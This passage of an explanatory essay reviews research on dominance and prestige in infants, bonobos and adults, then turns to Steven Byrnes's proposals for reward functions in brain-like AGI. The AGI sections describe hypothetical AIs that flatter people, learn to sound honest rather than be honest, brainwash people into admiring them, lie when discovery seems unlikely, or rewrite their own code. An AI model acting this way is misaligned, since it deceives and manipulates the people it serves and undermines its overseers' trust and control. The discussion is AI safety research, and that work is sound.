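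When a newcomer, C, replaced B, the infants no longer expected A to win. They seemed to treat dominance as a relationship between two individuals, as Drews's definition does, rather than as a power A had over everyone. In another experiment, 15-month-olds saw A push B out of a small enclosure and then expected A to win a contest over an object too. The evidence was stronger at 15 months than at 12.

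Infants can also combine what they know about different pairs. In a later experiment, infants who saw A beat B and B beat C expected A to beat C.

None of these experiments shows why the infants think the loser gives way. They may think it fears being hurt, or that it simply expects to fail. Another cue, closer to skill, is the ability to get past an obstacle in a physically impossible way. *Preverbal infants expect agents exhibiting counterintuitive capacities to gain access* reports that infants aged 12 to 16 months expect a character with this ability to win a contested reward. But the infants might see such a character as a formidable rival, so the result isn't evidence that they expect others to admire it.

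### When do infants distinguish a leader from a bully?

Margoni and colleagues based their test on the idea that fear works best when the feared person is present. They showed 21-month-olds a cartoon in which three characters were playing with a ball when a fourth arrived. In one version, the three bowed to the newcomer, said "Ohhhh!" and handed over the ball. In another, the newcomer hit each of them on the head with a stick and took it.

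Next, the newcomer told the three that it was time for bed, and they went into a house. The newcomer then usually left. The three either stayed inside and closed their eyes or went back out.

| Who gave the order | Looking time if the three obeyed | Looking time if they disobeyed |
|---|---|---|
| A leader, who left | 35.3 seconds | 46.9 seconds |
| A bully, who left | 45.1 seconds | 42.3 seconds |
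| A bully, who stayed | 35.1 seconds | 44.0 seconds |
| A friendly character with no power, who left | 42.5 seconds | 35.7 seconds |

Infants looked longer when the three characters disobeyed a leader who had left or a bully who was still there. When the bully had left, infants looked for about the same time whether the three obeyed or disobeyed, perhaps because the three might either take the chance to go out or obey for fear that the bully would come back. The results with the friendly character rule out the idea that infants expect people to obey anyone they get on with.

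This is the most direct evidence that very young children distinguish force from respect. Ninety-six infants took part, with 16 in each of six conditions (the first two rows of the table each combine two conditions). The researchers excluded another 30, including 16 who looked for the maximum time in both pairs of test scenes. Margoni later wrote that the findings still needed replication.

However, the leader may not be an example of prestige. The character gives an order, as a parent or nursery teacher would, whereas a prestigious person's influence doesn't depend on a right to command. The leader also shows no skill or knowledge. Margoni and colleagues accept that infants could have seen the leader as an authority, a prestigious individual or some mixture of the two. A test for prestige could show the newcomer opening a box that the other three had failed to open, and giving no orders.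 Infants who understood prestige might then expect the three to copy the newcomer, or offer it the ball, without being forced.

### Do toddlers like winners?

Infants may prefer the loser of a conflict even when they can predict the winner. In experiments by Ashley Thomas and Barbara Sarnecka, two puppets tried to get past each other, and one gave way. UC Irvine's *Babies prefer those who defer in conflicts, toddlers pick winners* (2019) reports that 24 of 30 infants aged 10 to 16 months reached for the puppet that had given way. When the puppets struggled over a rattle, 15 of 17 infants chose the one that gave it up. Infants had no preference when both puppets got what they wanted without a conflict.

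Among toddlers aged 21 to 31 months, 20 of 23 chose the puppet that got past the other. But when the winner had knocked the other puppet down, 18 of 22 chose the loser. *Toddlers prefer those who win but not when they win by force* reports five further experiments that ruled out other explanations.

Thomas and Sarnecka suggest that infants avoid high-ranking individuals, as low-ranking animals sometimes do, while toddlers have started to see them as possible sources of benefits. Infants might also choose losers out of sympathy. *Rudimentary Sympathy in Preverbal Infants* found that 10-month-olds preferred the victim of an attack to the attacker.

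The toddler result fits the distinction between dominance and prestige, but children had no way to tell from the puppet show why the loser gave way. The loser might have been polite or afraid, or might have thought the other puppet had a better claim. The age of the change is also approximate. UC Irvine places it between 16 and 21 months because the infant study tested children only up to 16 months old and the toddler study tested them only from 21 months.

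Twenty-three coin tosses would produce a split as uneven as 20 to 3 only about once in 2,000 tries, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. But the helper experiment also relied on infants reaching for a character, and its result disappeared when many laboratories repeated it. The toddler experiments need to be repeated in many laboratories too.

### Do bonobos prefer winners too?

In *Bonobos Prefer Individuals that Hinder Others over Those that Help*, Krupenye and Hare (2018) tested 43 bonobos aged 4 to 19 at a sanctuary in the Democratic Republic of Congo. Hare had argued that bonobos evolved to be less aggressive, so they seemed a good candidate for an ape that shares the human liking for helpers.

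In the first experiment, 24 bonobos watched a cartoon like the one Hamlin used, then chose between pieces of apple under paper cut-outs of the helper and the hinderer. They chose the hinderer 62.5% of the time. Next, bonobos watched one person try to return a dropped toy to its owner while another snatched it away. Adult bonobos approached the snatcher on 61% of trials, but younger ones showed no clear preference.

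A third experiment tested which person each of 18 adult bonobos preferred before and after they saw the snatching. Ten shifted towards the snatcher and three shifted away. In the last experiment, the bonobos watched one cartoon character repeatedly drive another from a spot that both wanted. They chose the dominant character 60% of the time, and again only adults showed a clear preference.

Krupenye and Hare suggest that bonobos see hinderers as dominant and therefore as useful allies. They also suggest that humans evolved a preference for helpers after our ancestors split from those of other apes. The failed replication weakens this second idea, because human infants may not prefer helpers either.

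Bonobos favoured characters that won by snatching or driving others away, while toddlers avoided a puppet that won by force. But this compares human toddlers with adult apes. Both species' preferences seem to change with age, so the species could differ less than the experiments suggest. Human adults sometimes want a forceful leader too, especially when their group feels threatened. Researchers could test how much the species differ by showing the same scenes to children, human adults and apes of different ages.

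### Whom do preschoolers copy and put in charge?

Chudek and colleagues tested for prestige-biased learning in 23 children aged three and four, who were old enough to answer questions and copy adults. The children watched a video of two adults playing with the same toy in different ways while two bystanders watched only one of the adults, for ten seconds. They then saw each adult alone, choosing things such as which objects to use with a new toy or which drink to taste, and then chose for themselves from the same options.

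The odds of a child copying an adult were 2.37 times as high if the bystanders had watched that adult. In a choice between two adults, this works out to children copying the watched adult about 61% of the time and the other about 39%.

In a second experiment, 48 children copied an adult more often in the kind of activity that bystanders had watched her do. If the bystanders had watched her use objects, the children copied her later use of objects but not her choice of food, and vice versa if they had watched her eat. The children copied the watched adult about 69% of the time within the same kind of activity and 52% of the time outside it. In this test, they were more selective than the Fijian villagers who wanted to learn about fishing from a good yam grower.

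Most of the children couldn't say which adult the bystanders had watched, and they didn't particularly want to play with her. So children may use other people's attention to decide whom to copy without admiring that person or giving up anything for her. They also learn from people they don't respect. Margoni and colleagues cite an experiment in which preschoolers believed a dominant character over a subordinate one.

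When asked directly about rank, children use more cues as they get older. *Infants' representation of social hierarchies in absence of physical dominance* reviews evidence that three-year-olds judge rank by who makes decisions, who is older and who gets more. Four- and five-year-olds also consider who imitates whom, a cue closer to prestige. *How do preschoolers and adults ascribe authority?* (2025) reports that preschoolers gave more authority to taller people and ignored whether someone refused to help, while adults ignored height and took refusals to help into account.

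Stories can contrast the two kinds of power more directly. *Children's social evaluation toward prestige-based and dominance-based powerholders* pairs a scary king who scolds wrongdoers with a kind king who shares knowledge, and a strong child whom others fear with a child who is good at skipping and teaches others how. Children can easily understand these pairs, but a child who prefers the second character in each might be responding to kindness rather than skill. Adding an expert who is unfriendly but harmless would help separate the two.

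Both kinds of leader appear among classmates by late childhood. *Positive and Negative Leadership in Late Childhood* found that some popular leaders defended their peers and others bullied them. The two groups had similar individual traits, but the defenders had more friends and faced less rejection. Similarly, in the adult studies, people tended to like prestigious groupmates more than dominant ones.

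### Does early understanding mean that it is innate?

Chudek and colleagues call a trait innate if it develops reliably across the environments people usually encounter. By that definition, an innate trait can appear late, as puberty does, and a learned one can appear early. The age at which children begin to tell force from respect therefore can't show whether the ability is innate or learned.

Infants have plenty of chances to learn about rank. A 10-month-old may have seen an older sibling take toys from a smaller child, and a 21-month-old has probably been told to go to bed hundreds of times. Margoni and colleagues accept that children might learn to obey an absent parent but ignore an absent bossy sibling. Thomas told MEL Magazine that "two years is fairly old from a developmental psychology perspective".

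Thomsen and colleagues reply that experience with siblings would help only if infants could see what a quarrel over a toy has in common with two blocks getting in each other's way, which would require some idea of conflicting goals. This is a good argument that infants understand more than movement, but infants could have learned about goals too.

There is a similar dispute about copying. Heyes (2017), in *When does social learning become cultural learning?*, argues that researchers should distinguish the uses of selective copying from the mental processes that produce it, and consider ordinary attention and learning as possible explanations. Chudek and colleagues argue that if bystanders had only made one adult more noticeable, children should have copied her in everything. But a child might also have formed a simple association between that adult and toys, or food.

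Several experiments could help separate an evolved expectation from fast learning.

- Compare babies of the same age with and without older siblings. If they learn about rank by watching conflicts, those with siblings should expect the bigger block to win sooner.
- Compare premature babies with babies born at full term. A baby born two months early has had two more months of experience at the same time since conception. If the expectation depends mainly on brain development, it should appear at the same time since conception. If it depends on experience, it should appear at about the same time since birth.
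- Teach some infants that large characters win and others that small ones do, with equally good evidence. If both groups learn equally fast, they probably had no built-in bias towards size.
- Test children in societies that differ in how much authority parents use and how often children see violence. An evolved distinction between leaders and bullies should appear everywhere, though perhaps not at exactly the same age.

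The training experiment could also detect a mixture of the two, in which infants have evolved to learn some rules about rank more easily than others. By 10 months, though, infants may already have learned that bigger people tend to win. Researchers could run a cleaner test with newly hatched chicks by raising them without letting them see a fight, then checking whether they expect the larger of two animated birds to win.

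## Do the two motives come from separate drives?

The experiments with children tested what they understand about rank, not how much they want it. Many adults want high rank, and some seem to care far more about being admired than about being obeyed. One explanation is that people have two innate drives, one for prestige and one for dominance. An innate drive is a genetically specified source of reward or displeasure, such as hunger or pain, from which a person learns what to seek and avoid.

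Arguments for two drives often run together three claims:

- People differ separately in how much they want prestige and how much they want dominance.
- The two motives involve different hormones or brain activity.
- Each motive has its own innate circuit.

The first claim could be true without the other two. Some people love chess and have no interest in tennis, but the brain presumably has no innate circuit for either. Different brain activity for the two motives wouldn't prove the third claim, because learning changes the brain too.

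### Do people differ separately in the two motives?

Cheng, Tracy and Henrich's 2010 questionnaire measures how much prestige people have, not how much they want, so Suessenbach, Loughnan and colleagues (2019) wrote a new one in *The dominance, prestige, and leadership account of social power motives*. They define the dominance motive as a desire to coerce others into doing what one wants, and the prestige motive as a desire for admiration and respect, mainly for one's skills and knowledge. They added a leadership motive, the desire to take responsibility for a group and direct it towards a shared goal.

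In a sample of 400 people, a statistical model with three motives fitted the answers much better than models with one or two. This is weaker evidence for separate motives than it seems, because the researchers had chosen questions that each reflected mainly one motive. Scores for the three motives were also correlated, at 0.39 to 0.53. The model fitted even better when it included a general desire for power that influenced all the answers, which accounted for 47% of the variation that the questions shared.

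By contrast, students' reputations for dominance and prestige were almost uncorrelated. People who want one kind of status may tend to want the other, even if they rarely get both. But some people tick "very important to me" more readily than others, which would raise the correlation between any two motives.

The motives differ most clearly in the other traits they go with.

| Trait | Correlation with dominance motive | Correlation with prestige motive | Correlation with leadership motive |
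|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal aggression | 0.54 | No clear link | 0.21 |
| Anger | 0.35 | No clear link | 0.01 |
| Fear of losing one's reputation | 0.19 | About 0.55 | 0.22 |
| Narcissistic rivalry (putting others down) | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Narcissistic admiration (wanting to seem special) | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.56 |

The questionnaire predicts behaviour less well. In one experiment, 250 people could share £3 with a stranger. People with a stronger dominance motive tended to give less, but the correlation was only −0.17, and it was clear only after two other players had apparently given the participant nothing. In another experiment, 550 people could donate part of their pay to charity and believed that the top donors would be named on a list. The researchers had predicted that people with a stronger prestige motive would donate more, but they did not, possibly because being named on a list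 of strangers offered little admiration. A later, exploratory analysis found that people with a stronger prestige motive were slightly more likely to donate something.

The leadership motive best predicted a person's rank at work, with a correlation of 0.28 in an American sample and 0.47 in a British one. Neither of the other two motives improved the prediction. If separate scores were enough to show separate drives, there would have to be a third drive for leadership.

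How separate the motives look also depends on the questions asked. Tackett, Brandes and colleagues (2025), in *Dominance and Prestige Motivations to Lead in Adolescence*, gave an older questionnaire to 388 adolescents and 563 young adults. The two motives correlated at about 0.3 in both groups, but a model with two separate motives fitted the answers poorly. Suessenbach and colleagues had already criticised this questionnaire's dominance scale for asking more about leading than about coercing. In a German questionnaire described in *Assessing 16 Fundamental Motives With Fewer Than 50 Items*, the motives for dominance and status overlapped so much that the researchers had trouble telling them apart, and they suggest adding more about aggression to the dominance questions. Many other questionnaires exist, and *Structuring Hierarchy Concepts* (Körner, Overbeck and Schütz, 2025) reviews 67 scales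 for power, status, dominance and prestige.

So the first claim is partly right. People differ in which kind of status they want, but those who want one kind often want the other too.

### Are there two kinds of pride?

If dominance and prestige had separate drives, success in each might feel different. Cheng, Tracy and Henrich tested this in 2010 by measuring two kinds of pride. People high in "authentic" pride describe themselves with words such as "accomplished" and "confident", and people high in "hubristic" pride with words such as "arrogant" and "conceited". Authentic pride correlated with prestige and hubristic pride with dominance, both when students rated their own status and when teammates rated college athletes.

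Tackett and colleagues add that peers described dominant people as less helpful and moral than others, and prestigious people as more helpful and moral, but saw both groups as good leaders.

The pattern fits two separate drives, but it could also come from the words used to describe pride. "Arrogant" is close to what people already dislike about someone domineering, so its link with dominance is not surprising. A person might also have a single feeling of pride and describe it differently depending on what caused it.

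### Do hormones or brain scans separate the motives?

Testosterone can increase rewarding as well as punishing, although it seems an obvious candidate for a dominance hormone. In *Testosterone causes both prosocial and antisocial status-enhancing behaviors in human males*, Dreher and colleagues (2016) gave 40 young men an injection of testosterone or a placebo. The men then played a bargaining game in which another player offered them part of a sum of money. After accepting or rejecting the offer, they could pay to punish or reward that player. Men on testosterone punished more after unfair offers and gave larger rewards after generous ones.

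The researchers concluded that testosterone encourages whatever behaviour raises a man's status in the situation. If so, it acts on something that dominance and prestige share. But the sample was small, the game didn't measure status, and testosterone might simply have made the men react more strongly to how others treated them.

According to the dual-hormone hypothesis, testosterone promotes status-seeking mainly when the stress hormone cortisol is low. *A meta-analytical evaluation of the dual-hormone hypothesis* (Dekkers et al., 2019) pooled the evidence and found an average effect of only about −0.06 on the correlation scale, which would explain less than half a percent of the differences between people.

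Brain scans suggest that praise is rewarding. Izuma, Saito and Sadato (2008), in *Processing of Social and Monetary Rewards in the Human Striatum*, scanned 19 people while they won money and while they read what strangers supposedly thought of them. Praise and money activated overlapping parts of the striatum. Wake and Izuma later found that the two rewards also produced similar patterns of activity there, but this was a reanalysis of the same scans, not an independent replication.

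These results don't show that the pleasure of praise is innate, because money activates the same region and the desire for money is learned. The experiment also didn't include an equivalent reward for dominance, such as seeing a rival back down, so it can't show whether the two motives use different circuits.

### How might a drive for admiration work?

In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), Steven Byrnes proposes a circuit for each motive.

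Byrnes asks how an innate drive could respond to admiration. On his view, innate drives depend on fixed circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem, while the cortex learns about the world from scratch. Genes can make sugar rewarding because the tongue has a sensor for it, but the body has no sensor for admiration. A nod from a celebrated surgeon, for example, means something only to a person who has learned who the surgeon is.

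Suppose the older surgeon looks up during an operation, meets the younger one's eyes and smiles. In Byrnes's model, five things happen in the younger surgeon's brain.

1. Fixed circuits in the brainstem detect the face and the eye contact, and signal that another person is the focus of attention.
2. For a fraction of a second, the brain stops attending to the younger surgeon's own bodily feelings. What the younger surgeon has learned about smiles, and about this person, fills the gap with an impression of how the older surgeon feels.
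3. Some brain cells have learned to recognise pleasure from the younger surgeon's own experience. They now respond to the older surgeon's apparent pleasure. Because of the signal in step 1, the hypothalamus treats this as someone else's pleasure.
4. A setting for "friend" or "enemy" determines whether that is good news. A friend's pleasure is rewarding and an enemy's is unpleasant.
5. The younger surgeon's own physiological arousal, which is higher when an encounter feels important, makes the reward stronger.

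Byrnes describes the circuit in words and diagrams, but it amounts roughly to

reward = *f* × *a* × *p*

where *f* runs from −1 for an enemy to 1 for a friend, *a* is arousal and *p* is the other person's apparent pleasure, which is negative if they seem displeased. Suppose *f* is 0.5 and *p* is 1. A smile from a colleague who causes an arousal of 1 is worth 0.5, and the same smile from the celebrated surgeon, who causes an arousal of 4, is worth 2. A frown from the surgeon (*p* = −1) costs 2.

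This circuit produces compassion because it rewards you when your friends are happy. It also produces a desire for admiration, because it responds most strongly when someone turns to look at you or calls your name, and at that moment they are usually thinking about you. If they look pleased, they are often pleased *with* you. You therefore learn to do things that make important people feel good about you, which includes seeking prestige. Byrnes now calls this source of reward Approval Reward, and he thinks that imagining someone's approval can trigger a weaker version of it.

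The same circuit could help explain why followers defer. If an expert's approval is rewarding, a learner has an immediate reason to bring gifts and help with the expert's projects, without having to work out what the lessons are worth.

The model is also a reason to be careful with questionnaires. Some people are compassionate but not very interested in admiration, and others are the reverse. Byrnes explains this with a single circuit. Someone who reacts strongly to eye contact but hardly notices people across the room will mostly learn to seek admiration, while someone with the opposite pattern will mostly learn compassion. If one circuit can produce two motives that vary separately, separate scores for dominance and prestige can't show that those motives have separate circuits.

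### How might a drive for dominance work?

Byrnes suggests that a parallel circuit rewards signs that another person feels fear or submission. Like the first circuit, it would use a brief impression of the other person's feelings and grow stronger with arousal. It would also respond most when the other person was looking at you, so you would learn to seek submission to yourself in particular. He calls this a "drive to feel feared". It could have evolved because an animal whose rivals submit gets food and mates without fighting.

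Byrnes notes that the circuit could go wrong when a bully threatens both you and a friend. If your friend submitted, you might find your friend's fear rewarding. He suggests that the circuit switches off when you are afraid too.

When a friend looks frightened of you, the first circuit should make this unpleasant and the second should make it rewarding. This conflict might explain why many people dislike frightening their friends but enjoy seeing a rival back down. It also makes the theory harder to test, because almost any reaction could fit some balance between the two circuits.

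Both circuits are hypothetical. Nobody has identified the cells that would signal "friend", "enemy" or "this person is afraid of me", though Byrnes guesses that some of them are in the middle part of the hypothalamus. He calls his specific examples "oversimplified at best". The circuits that affect which mouse backs out of a tube don't provide the missing evidence, because they seem to change how hard a mouse competes, and nobody has shown that they make another mouse's submission rewarding.

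Byrnes suggests a way to look for the cells behind step 1, which signal that another person is the focus of attention. Researchers could first identify the brainstem cells that detect faces, then trace where those cells send signals and study each target in turn.

### What has Byrnes changed his mind about?

In an earlier essay, *Social status part 2/2*, Byrnes proposed one drive to feel liked or admired and another to feel feared. He has since revised the first several times.

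Byrnes at first thought that people want approval mainly from those they admire. By the end of 2024, he had decided that this desire depends on how important the encounter feels, though whether the other person is a friend or an enemy still matters. Praise from a boss you only mildly admire can therefore mean a lot to you. Byrnes mentions that his nine-year-old loved to impress his parents but hardly cared about a four-year-old who idolised him. That example fits both views, since a nine-year-old probably neither admires a four-year-old nor finds the encounter important.

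In notes added to *Valence & Liking / Admiring* in May 2025, he also dropped the idea that liking a skateboarder is enough to make you want to skateboard. The skateboarder may be exciting to think about, but your own skateboarding doesn't bring the same reward, so he expects you to learn the difference. That leaves the hope of approval as the main reason to copy an admired person. But this hope doesn't easily explain why preschoolers copied an adult whom bystanders had watched, because most of them couldn't say which adult that was and they had no particular wish to play with her.

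In May 2026 he wrote that he now sees the desire for admiration as one result of Approval Reward rather than as a separate drive. Approval Reward also leads people to seek credit, avoid blame and follow norms. By June he was advising readers to skip the old essay. The third version of his full account, the May preprint *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), is still subtitled "a sketch".

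These revisions concern the prestige half of the theory. Byrnes has worked much less on the dominance half, so the case for two drives is less developed than the case for Approval Reward.

### Does psychopathy separate the two drives?

A condition that removed one motive and spared the other would be better evidence for separate drives than any correlation. Byrnes thinks psychopathy, a lasting lack of empathy and guilt, may come close. On his account, many people with psychopathy have unusually low physiological arousal. Since arousal multiplies Approval Reward, other people's approval would mean little to them, while hunger and other drives would work normally. Their desire to be feared could still be strong.

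As evidence, he points out that people with psychopathy are known for seeking pity. Being pitied helps a person get favours but makes others admire them less, so someone who craved admiration would tend to avoid it. Tackett and colleagues also cite a study in which people who rated themselves as more dominant reported more psychopathy and sadism than people who rated themselves as more prestigious.

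But arousal also multiplies the reward for being feared, so low arousal should weaken both motives. Byrnes thinks the desire for dominance may be strong in some people with psychopathy and weak in others, but low arousal alone doesn't explain why it would be strong in any of them. They might also seek power only to get money or sex, which would require no drive for dominance. The evidence about pity is mostly anecdotal.

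### Could there be one status drive, or none?

One rival theory is that people have a single drive for status and learn which route works for them. A strong boy might gain status by bullying his classmates, then find as an engineer that good designs earn him more of it. The general desire for power in Suessenbach and colleagues' data fits this theory, as does the finding that testosterone increased both punishment and generosity.

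Another rival explanation is that people want status only as a means to other things. *Social status part 2/2* points out that anyone who gets their way more often can eat what they like and talk about what interests them, so everybody has some reason to want influence. Research on cynicism suggests that this explanation is at least partly true. Stavrova (2023), in *Cynical people desire power but rarely acquire it*, found that cynical people had a stronger dominance motive but not a stronger prestige or leadership motive. They wanted power more to avoid being exploited than to exploit others. A lifetime of bad experiences could therefore strengthen the dominance motive but not the prestige motive, without any difference in innate drives.

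Byrnes argues that the usefulness of status isn't enough to explain why people want it. In *Valence & Liking / Admiring*, he writes that the desire for admiration starts early in life, develops reliably and persists even when admiration brings no other benefit. He also argues that the brain learns to repeat an action only if a reward follows within about a second, or if the person is consciously pursuing a further goal. People who enjoy a compliment are rarely thinking about its long-term benefits, so the compliment itself must be rewarding.

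The persistence of the desire is his best evidence, but learned rewards can persist too. A child's parents may smile thousands of times just before they give a hug or a treat. Approval could become rewarding in much the same way as money does, and continue to feel good even when nothing follows.

### What experiment could tell these theories apart?

People who have eaten a lot of chocolate usually want less chocolate but may still want crisps. A similar test could show whether admiration and submission from others satisfy the same desire.

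Participants would play short video games for fixed pay against strangers they would never meet. After each round, they could spend a little of that pay to see the other player's reaction. The other players would be actors. Some would look impressed by the participant's skill, some would nervously give way, and some, as a control, would look pleased about something unrelated to the participant. The researchers would then give half the participants plenty of free admiration and the other half plenty of free submission, and measure again what they would pay for each.

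| Theory | Will people pay for reactions that bring no other benefit? | What will they want less of after plenty of admiration? |
|---|---|---|
| Two separate drives | Yes, for both kinds | Mainly admiration |
| One drive for status | Yes, for both kinds | Admiration and submission |
| Status only as a means | Less and less, as they learn that nothing follows | Neither in particular |

The test works only if people want less admiration once they have had enough of it. Byrnes has similarly suggested that people who are used to admiration get less pleasure from it. The researchers could check the test's assumption by measuring whether free admiration reduces people's demand for it at all.

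Researchers could also test Byrnes's circuit more directly by showing the same admiring smile with and without eye contact. His model predicts that participants will pay more for the smile with eye contact, even when they know that both players were equally impressed. If people cared only about their standing, they should pay the same for both smiles. The control players would show how much of the difference came from a general liking for eye contact.

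A clear result for two desires still wouldn't prove that each has an innate circuit, since people can tire of chess without tiring of tennis, and neither desire needs an innate circuit of its own. To test for separate circuits, researchers would need to find the cells involved and switch them off. Macaques would be a good choice because a subordinate silently bares its teeth to show submission. A macaque could press one lever to see a groupmate do this and another to see a groupmate approach in a friendly way, which is the closest reward to admiration that researchers could easily offer a monkey. If silencing one group of cells in the hypothalamus made the monkey stop pressing the first lever but not the second, and silencing another group did the reverse, the two rewards would depend on at least partly separate circuits. Repeating the test in young monkeys with little experience of rank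 would help show whether those circuits are innate.

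## What would status drives do in an artificial general intelligence?

Nobody has found the brain cells behind a desire to be admired or feared, but a programmer could write a rough version of either desire into a machine. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, studies human social instincts largely to learn which would make a powerful AI safer. He would try to build something like Approval Reward into such an AI, but he sees no use for a desire to be feared. An AI might also come to seek approval or rank without anyone intending it, as some programs already do.

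### What is brain-like AGI?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical AI that could do almost any mental work a person can. Byrnes works on one possible form, brain-like AGI, which would learn the way he thinks the brain does. It would build a model of the world, use it to predict where its plans would lead, and come to favour the kinds of plans that had brought reward. A piece of code called the reward function would determine what counted as rewarding, as innate drives do in people.

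An essay in Asterisk explains Byrnes's view that the parts of the brain that learn have much the same structure in squirrels and humans. On this view, squirrels learn to bury nuts and humans learn to deceive each other largely because evolution gave them different reward functions.

Programmers would have to choose a machine's rewards. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes (2026) calls this choice by far the most important opportunity to make brain-like AGI safe. He imagines that a laboratory has already built such a system, rivals are at most a year or two behind, and the programmers ask him what reward function to write. Without a good answer, he expects a "ruthless sociopath AI" that lies and cheats whenever doing so brings more reward. He thinks this scenario would probably end in human extinction, and he expects even his favourite plan to fail.

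The scenario assumes that language models won't become general intelligences first. The essay in Asterisk accepts that if they do, Byrnes's theory of the brain has little to offer AI safety. A commenter on another of his essays, *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026), doubts his view that systems trained largely by imitation will stay limited, and points out that the language model GPT-5.4 Pro has solved an open problem in mathematics.

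### How could a machine come to seek status?

Programmers could build in a status drive, so that signs of admiration or submission were rewarding in themselves. An AI could also learn to seek approval if training rewarded it for being approved of, as when people score its answers. Or it could seek status because an agent that others give way to gets more of whatever it wants.

| Why the machine seeks status | When it should stop | What a designer could change |
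|---|---|---|
| A built-in drive | Not even when status brings nothing else | The reward function |
| Training that rewards approval | After enough training that doesn't | What the trainers reward |
| Usefulness | When status no longer helps | What the machine can gain from status |

In *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Rachum, Nakar and colleagues (2024) found that learning programs can form a pecking order solely because it is useful. They put the programs in groups of six, paired them at random and had each pair play a version of the hawk–dove game. A hawk got 5 against a dove, and the dove got −2. Two doves got 0 each, and two hawks got −10 each. Each program's only input was its opponent's identity, and it got no reward for rank itself.

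In all 300 groups, the programs settled into a stable hierarchy. They produced 248 different hierarchies, only 17 of which contained a loop, such as A dominating B, B dominating C and C dominating A. Which program ended up on top was arbitrary. New groups could also learn a hierarchy from old ones.

Most of the programs do better with a hierarchy than without one. If they couldn't tell one another apart and all played hawk equally often, the stable share of hawk moves would be 5/13, or 38%, and each program would average −0.77 a game. In a strict rank order, the average is 1.5. The lowest program gets −2 a game, but the other five all do better than −0.77. Even the lowest wouldn't gain by switching to hawk, because it would get −10 against another hawk instead of −2.

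An AI could try to dominate people without having any drive for dominance, if it learned that they would give in. Leaving such a drive out of the reward function would not prevent this.

### Why give a machine a desire for approval?

Byrnes worries that a powerful AI that cared only about human happiness might strap everyone to tables on heroin drips, whether or not they agreed. Humans have a similar motive, which he calls Sympathy Reward, but most would never do this to anyone. He thinks a large part of the reason is Approval Reward, which leads people to respect what others want, follow norms and take pride in being honest.

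*"Act-based approval-directed agents"* explains how pride could prevent deception. Alex admires Hugh, who values honesty, and thinks of a trick that would convince Hugh that Alex is honest. If Alex judged the plan by how Hugh would feel afterwards, it would seem good, because Hugh would be impressed. But Alex also imagines how appalled Hugh would be by the plan itself, so it feels bad as soon as Alex considers it, even if it is certain to work.

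An AI might judge its plans in the same way, using a learned impression of a human supervisor. The AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed AIs of this kind in the 2010s. Byrnes doubts that Christiano's methods could build a powerful one, but he thinks human pride shows that a mind can work like this. One problem he names is that the AI's impression of the supervisor could be wrong. Another is that the supervisor might have no opinion about a plan that involves science no human understands.

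A commenter adds that if imagined approval drifts away from what is good, nothing in the real world corrects it. The commenter also can't think of any philosopher or strategist who works mainly for the imagined approval of historical or fictional figures, and suspects that such people want approval from the living. Byrnes responds only to the second point, saying that a few people who sometimes act out of pride are enough to show that brains can do it.

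### Which rewards would Byrnes leave out?

People can enjoy provoking an enemy or seeing one suffer. Byrnes would remove both rewards by holding the "friend" or "enemy" setting in his model constant, so that the AI never treats anyone as an enemy. He thinks sympathy for victims would still be enough reason for it to oppose bullies.

He is less sure that spite is easy to remove. In the model, the brain uses its own feelings to represent other people's, so an AI that had never felt spite might misread people who do. It might need a little spite, perhaps only during training. One commenter suspects, without offering a mechanism, that whatever produces friendship also tends to produce hostility, so a more capable AI would resist having only one of them.

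Byrnes gives the desire to be feared much less attention. He lists it with play, loneliness, love and lust as drives he thinks have no use in making AGI safe. If a machine were rewarded by human fear, it would have a reason to threaten people even when the threats gained it nothing else.

### Would it manipulate people into admiring it?

An AI that wanted admiration could earn or manufacture it. In Byrnes's most extreme example, a superintelligence brainwashes people into adoring it, then alters their brains so they can adore it even more.

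Ordinary training could also teach an AI to sound honest rather than be honest. Suppose Hugh praises an AI for a thousand answers that pleased him, some of them honest and others that only sounded honest. Sounding honest then predicts praise better than being honest does, so Byrnes expects the AI to learn it first. He thinks an AI that seeks immediate approval will flatter people, while one that seeks their eventual approval may try to brainwash them.

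### Would it follow norms if nobody could stop it?

Byrnes argues both sides of this question in a dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist. The pessimist points out that when Byrnes is tempted to lie, he pictures someone finding out and feels ashamed. If the shame would outweigh the gain from the lie by 100 to 1, lying is worthwhile only when the chance of discovery is below 1%. People can rarely be sure the chance is that low, but a superintelligence might be.

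The optimist replies that fear of disapproval doesn't explain Byrnes's behaviour. He worries about being caught even in lies that people wouldn't mind, yet he happily disagrees in public with people who will think less of him for it. Pride in being honest and correct explains both. Pride also need not aim at any outcome. Some people try to live in a way that Jesus or a cartoon character would approve of, without trying to manipulate that figure into approving.

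A commenter suggests that someone who defends an unpopular view may still expect others to eventually agree. If so, the person could be waiting for approval rather than doing without it.

The pessimist also argues that people start behaving badly when they are isolated or have unchecked power over others. The optimist's counterexample is Lee Kuan Yew, who led Singapore for three decades and, in Byrnes's opinion, "stayed pretty sane and humble". But Byrnes accepts that Lee's power was not absolute. Foragers can gang up on a bully, and even modern leaders can lose office. It is therefore hard to tell from human examples whether pride would be enough for an AI that no coalition could defeat. Byrnes concludes that pride could be enough, but only with the right design.

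Another danger is that the desire for human happiness could gradually outweigh the desire to act well. An AI might obey every norm while nudging the norms towards whatever produces the most pleasure. The optimist expects an AI with foresight to notice this and object. He adds that some intermediate strength of sympathy should work, since very strong sympathy would override everything else and very weak sympathy would do nothing. That doesn't follow, because an AI could become dangerous before its sympathy was strong enough to be useful. Byrnes treats the right balance as an open question.

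### Whose approval would count?

A reader of Byrnes's work fears that an AI might ignore human preferences, much as people ignore birds' preferences about food when choosing their own lunch. Another asks what would happen if many copies of an AI sought one another's approval instead of ours, since their values could then drift together.

Byrnes thinks humans have innate detectors for faces, voices and ways of moving, which help determine whom they care about. The detectors can miss people, as when one group dehumanises another, or respond to things with no feelings, such as teddy bears. He would give an AI similar detectors and tune them to humans. Programmers could even choose particular people for it to admire, which parents can't do for their teenagers.

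This might work at first, but a powerful AI could later change its own code or build successors. Byrnes expects an AI with the right motives to preserve them, though he says he hasn't thought about this carefully.

### Could curiosity lead to honesty?

Byrnes describes two ways someone might become a proud wine expert. Bob might admire people who love wine and want to impress them ("person-first"). Or he might love wine first, come to admire others who know about it, and then take pride in being like them ("desire-first").

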